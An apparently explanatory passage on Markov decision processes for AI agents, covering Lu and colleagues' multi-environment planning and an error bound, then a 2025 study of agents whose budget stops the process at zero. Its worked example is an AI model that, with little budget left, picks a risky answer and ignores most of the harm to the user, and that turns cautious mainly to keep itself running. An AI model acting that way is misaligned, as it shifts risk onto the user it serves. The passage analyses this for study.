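Lu and colleagues first find the best policy for every possible river, then treat that policy's value as the reward for choosing the river. This works because the robot's position resets at the start of each episode and its movements do not affect the next river. If its position carried over, or it could move stones during a crossing, the best movement might depend on which river should come next. The state would then have to include both the river and the position and, as with bandit superprocesses, the agent could no longer solve each river separately.

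They write that most traditional MDP theory doesn't apply when transition probabilities can change over time. That is true if the state records only the robot's position. If the state also records the current probabilities, the agent faces one larger MDP with fixed rules for how the river changes. They extend the idea to three levels with the example of legislation that affects a central bank's policies, which affect the economy. In principle, these levels could also be combined into a single process.

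The practical difficulty is that small errors about an environment can have large effects on its value. Lu and colleagues prove that if the estimated probabilities for each state and action are off by at most δ in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states), the error in optimal value is at most

γδV_max/(1 − γ)

where V_max is the largest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, V_max is 10 and the error can be as large as 0.9. Two environments whose estimated values differ by less than 1.8 could therefore be in the wrong order. Their algorithm also assumes that the reward function is known and the same in every environment, so it does not cover environments that change what the agent wants.

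### Staying in the game

An agent may also lose all its options by running out of money, energy or someone's patience. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give the agent a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the process stops when the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has, so a reward R counts as max(−b, R) when the budget is b.

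In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user will leave if it runs out. The assistant can ask vaguely for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90 per cent), −20 (10 per cent) | 7 | 8 |
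| Detailed | 10 (95 per cent), −100 (5 per cent) | 4.5 | 9 |

If only one round remains, an assistant with a budget of 10 gives the detailed answer. It would lose only 10, rather than 100, if the user were very dissatisfied, so it ignores most of the possible harm. The user, who bears the whole loss, would be better off with the moderate answer.

Survival matters more when many rounds remain. Suppose for simplicity that continuing is worth F after any answer. The vague answer is then worth 1 + F and the detailed one 9 + 0.95F, so the assistant should give the vague answer if F is above 160. At an average of 7 per round, about 23 further rounds are worth that much. This leaves out the fact that a larger budget makes the future more valuable, which favours taking a risk now. In the optimal policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a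 horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. They also proved that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward.

The agent's budget is the state of an ordinary MDP that includes a state the agent cannot leave. Caution and recklessness both result from maximising the same expected sum with different budgets and horizons, not from a preference for risk or survival. But the reward in this MDP differs from the one the designer specified, because the agent cannot lose more than its budget. Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing for an assistant with a budget of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest instead raising the reward for the neutral outcome, which only the vague answer can produce. No such adjustment could rule out the terrible outcome if every available action carried some risk of it.
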